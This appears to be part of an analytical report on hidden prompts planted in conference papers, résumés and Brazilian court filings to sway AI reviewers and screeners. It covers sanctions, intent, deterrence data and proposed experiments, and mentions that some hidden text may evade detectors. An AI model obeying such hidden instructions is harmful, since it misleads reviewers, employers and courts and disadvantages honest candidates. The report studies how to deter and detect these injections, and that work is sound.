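Some authors defend hidden prompts by pointing out that the reviewer wasn't supposed to use AI. ICML's comparison to bribery is a good reply but an inexact one, because a bribe can corrupt an honest reviewer, while a hidden prompt affects only a reviewer who has already given the paper to a model. Both are still unfair to other authors competing for the same places, who have a right to an honest process whatever the reviewer did. A conference can also punish the author and the reviewer separately, so neither breach has to excuse the other.

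The excuse doesn't apply at all if the recipient is allowed to use AI, as employers and Brazilian courts generally are.

Applicants have a stronger grievance when an employer doesn't tell them it uses AI screening, because they can't ask for a human review or point out the software's mistakes. The employer also has less reason to complain if an applicant hides a message to the AI. But its secrecy doesn't weaken the complaint of honest applicants who lose an interview to someone who cheated.

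Employers could address both problems by telling applicants that they use AI, that they check for hidden text, and what happens if they find it. The anonymous computer scientist whose paper a conference rejected had not realised that a hidden prompt would be a problem, and some applicants may not realise it either. A clear notice would remove that excuse. It might also give some applicants the idea, though the trick is already widely known. Neither Mintz nor Ohio Employer Law Blog recommends such a notice.

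Courts also have duties when they process filings with AI. If Ramos Neto is right that failing to detect hidden text breaches the CNJ's resolution, a party harmed by such text may have a complaint against the court as well as against the opponent. That would give the court a reason to improve its software, but the lawyer who hid the text would be no less responsible.

### Intent, effect and shared responsibility

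Courts and conferences punish attempts whether or not they succeed. Justice Cristiano Zanin voted for a fine even though, as Macia reports, he said he doesn't use AI to analyse cases. In Parauapebas, the court's AI tool Galileu blocked processing of the suspicious text and raised an alert, according to an official account that the CNJ cites. ICML's ban also covers attempts.

There are good reasons to penalise hidden instructions without requiring proof that they had an effect. To prove an effect, an investigator would have to show what the model would have produced without the hidden text and whether a person relied on the difference. The effect also depends on the recipient's software, which the sender doesn't control, so two people who hid the same sentence could be treated differently only because their recipients used different models.

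Intent can be hard to prove too. Hiding a command is always deliberate, as CIJMG says, but the person who signed or submitted the document may not have known about it. According to Pontes, the lawyer in the 8 January case said that another lawyer had prepared the petition under a division of work. Moraes imposed the fine anyway. The fine could be justified if he disbelieved this account or if lawyers are responsible for everything they file, but in the second case it would punish carelessness rather than deceit.

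Under its rule on co-authors, ICML does not have to establish who knew about a hidden prompt. The rule also encourages all the authors to check a paper before they submit it, but it can harm people who had no chance to check it. If one author hides a prompt in a paper without telling a colleague, ICML could, under the rule's wording, reject the colleague's other submissions, including one written with a student who never had access to the manipulated paper.

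A fairer approach would use intent to decide whether to penalise someone, and potential harm to decide how severely. The fines at the Supreme Federal Court don't follow this pattern. Moraes fined the lawyer in the 8 January case more for one short instruction than he and Zanin proposed fining the lawyer who hid a whole argument and a suggested ruling. The second lawyer had admitted responsibility, which may explain the lower proposed fine, but the potential harm was greater.

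### Why hidden text in résumés declined

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the share of hireEZ résumés flagged for hidden text fell after 2024 because applicants became more cautious, but the résumés don't show what applicants knew or feared.

Court fines can't have caused the decline, because the first well-known one dates from May 2026, five months after the data end. Warnings to job seekers had appeared earlier, but rejection by an employer is a weak deterrent. The graduate who told the New York Times about her experience had received one interview from about 60 applications before she hid any text. At that rate, she would have lost about a 1.7% chance of an interview by being disqualified from one job.

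The risk of being rejected might do little to deter an applicant from hiding text. Suppose the employer detects hidden text with probability *d* and always rejects the applicant when it does, and that undetected text multiplies the applicant's chance of an interview by *r*. Hiding text then improves the applicant's overall chance if (1 − *d*) × *r* is greater than 1. If employers catch half of all attempts, undetected text has to more than double the chance of an interview. If they catch a tenth, it has to raise the chance by more than about 11%. This calculation leaves out damage to the applicant's reputation and any moral objection to cheating.

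Recruiters had said publicly that hidden prompts were useless, so the decline could reflect doubts that they work more than fear of being caught. Applicants also have an easier alternative. Built In describes people using ChatGPT to write résumés that rank higher in screening software, and a résumé with the right keywords in visible text doesn't need hidden ones.

The trick may also have been a passing fashion. It spread on TikTok in 2024, and by late 2025 the rate in the tracking-system collection had returned to its pre-2024 range. A fading trend would produce this pattern. Fear of detection could too, if it deterred only newcomers, but one might expect it to deter some long-standing users as well and push the rate below that range.

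The fall in the job-matching collection, from about 1.5% to 1.0%, could reflect a change in who applied, even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose the total volume grew about tenfold, as Kingery's sevenfold figure implies. If the original kinds of applicant still hid text at a rate of 1.5% and the new ones did so at 0.94%, the combined rate would be (1.5% + 9 × 0.94%) / 10, or about 1.0%. That rate for new applicants is realistic, because the average in the tracking-system collection was 0.91%. Explaining the fall in the tracking-system collection would require a separate change in its employers or suppliers.

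The rate may also have fallen because applicants got better at hiding instructions. In the job-matching collection, it fell by about half a percentage point. If another 0.5% of résumés had begun to contain text that both detectors missed, a random sample of 100 cleared résumés would still have a 60% chance of including none, so the researchers' manual check couldn't rule this out. But most of the hidden instructions they found were crude, which makes a widespread shift to more sophisticated methods less likely.

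About 0.11% of résumés in the job-matching collection contained a hidden instruction to the model, compared with 0.04% in the tracking-system collection, which includes much older résumés. Zhang and colleagues think hidden instructions may be becoming more common. If applicants had become more afraid of getting caught, they would presumably have given up explicit commands first, because these are much harder to explain away than a list of skills. However, the collections cover different applicants as well as different periods, so the comparison is only weak evidence that applicants have not become more cautious.

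The most plausible explanation is that the trend faded and the mix of résumés changed. Caution may also have contributed, but the data contain no specific evidence of it.

### People who continued after a warning

A warning doesn't always stop someone from hiding text. In Connecticut, Elliott hid text in three more filings after the court objected to the hidden instructions. But the later messages didn't tell an AI what to do, so the warning may have discouraged the more serious conduct. The court had not yet imposed any penalty.

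Elliott had no lawyer, so no professional licence was at risk, and other litigants might have reacted differently. The eventual sanction is also a poor test of deterrence, because having to file on paper removes most of the opportunity to hide text, even if the person still wants to.

Brazilian courts kept finding hidden text after the Parauapebas ruling, but this does not necessarily show that fines don't work, because a court may find a document long after the lawyer filed it. According to the CNJ's judgment, the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) announced only days after the news from Parauapebas that it had found such petitions among its existing files. The STJ was already compiling them for possible sanctions. Some of the 40 or more filings it had found by November may therefore predate the ruling, which could not have deterred the lawyers who submitted those earlier ones.

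Stories of success may also reach more people than stories of punishment. Ohio Employer Law Blog relays a Reddit post by an applicant who reported getting an interview within 24 hours of hiding an instruction, with two more scheduled that week. The instruction matches word for word an example that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés. The blog's author doubts that anyone can know whether it caused the interviews. But the post describes a clear reward, while an applicant rejected for the same trick may never learn why and so can't warn others.

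### How to test whether penalties work

To measure deterrence, a court would need to compare the share of its filings that contained hidden text before and after it announced a penalty. It would have to use the same detector throughout and sort cases by filing date, not discovery date. A similar court that hadn't announced a penalty would provide a comparison, because national publicity or a change in lawyers' use of AI could affect both courts.

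The CNJ's proposed records would help. They could identify the document, the type of hidden content and the time of detection, and the court would already know the filing date. Because judges choose their own sanctions, researchers could eventually compare stricter and more lenient courts, though they would have to account for the fact that some courts may become strict because they already have a serious problem.

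Employers could run a more reliable test by randomly assigning notices to job advertisements. Some applicants would see no notice, some would be told that the employer rejects anyone who hides text, and others that the software ignores hidden text. If both notices reduced hidden text equally, doubts about whether it works would probably be enough to explain the effect. If the threat of rejection reduced it much more, that would be evidence of deterrence. The notices would have to be true, so the employer would need to remove hidden text from every group's applications before scoring them.

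A large employer could run this experiment. If 1% of applicants normally hide text, a study would need about 4,700 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5% at the usual statistical significance level. False alarms would raise that number somewhat. The hireEZ researchers sampled about 5,000 résumés a month from one product, so a group of that size is realistic.

Different explanations for the decline in hidden text also predict different patterns in ordinary résumé data.

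| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Fear of penalties | A larger fall among employers that announce checks and reject offenders |
| Doubt that the trick works | A fall after reports that it fails, even where employers announce no penalty |
| A passing fashion | A fall in the wording and methods that spread on social media, while older forms continue |
| A changed applicant pool | Little or no fall among similar applicants to the same employers |
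| Better hiding | A fall in the types of hidden text that detectors check, but not in a full manual inspection |

Conferences could collect similar evidence because they have the submitted files as well as the public versions. ICML could scan each year's submissions with the same detector and publish the share that contain hidden prompts. It could also check whether sanctioned authors hide prompts again, to learn whether punishment changes their behaviour.
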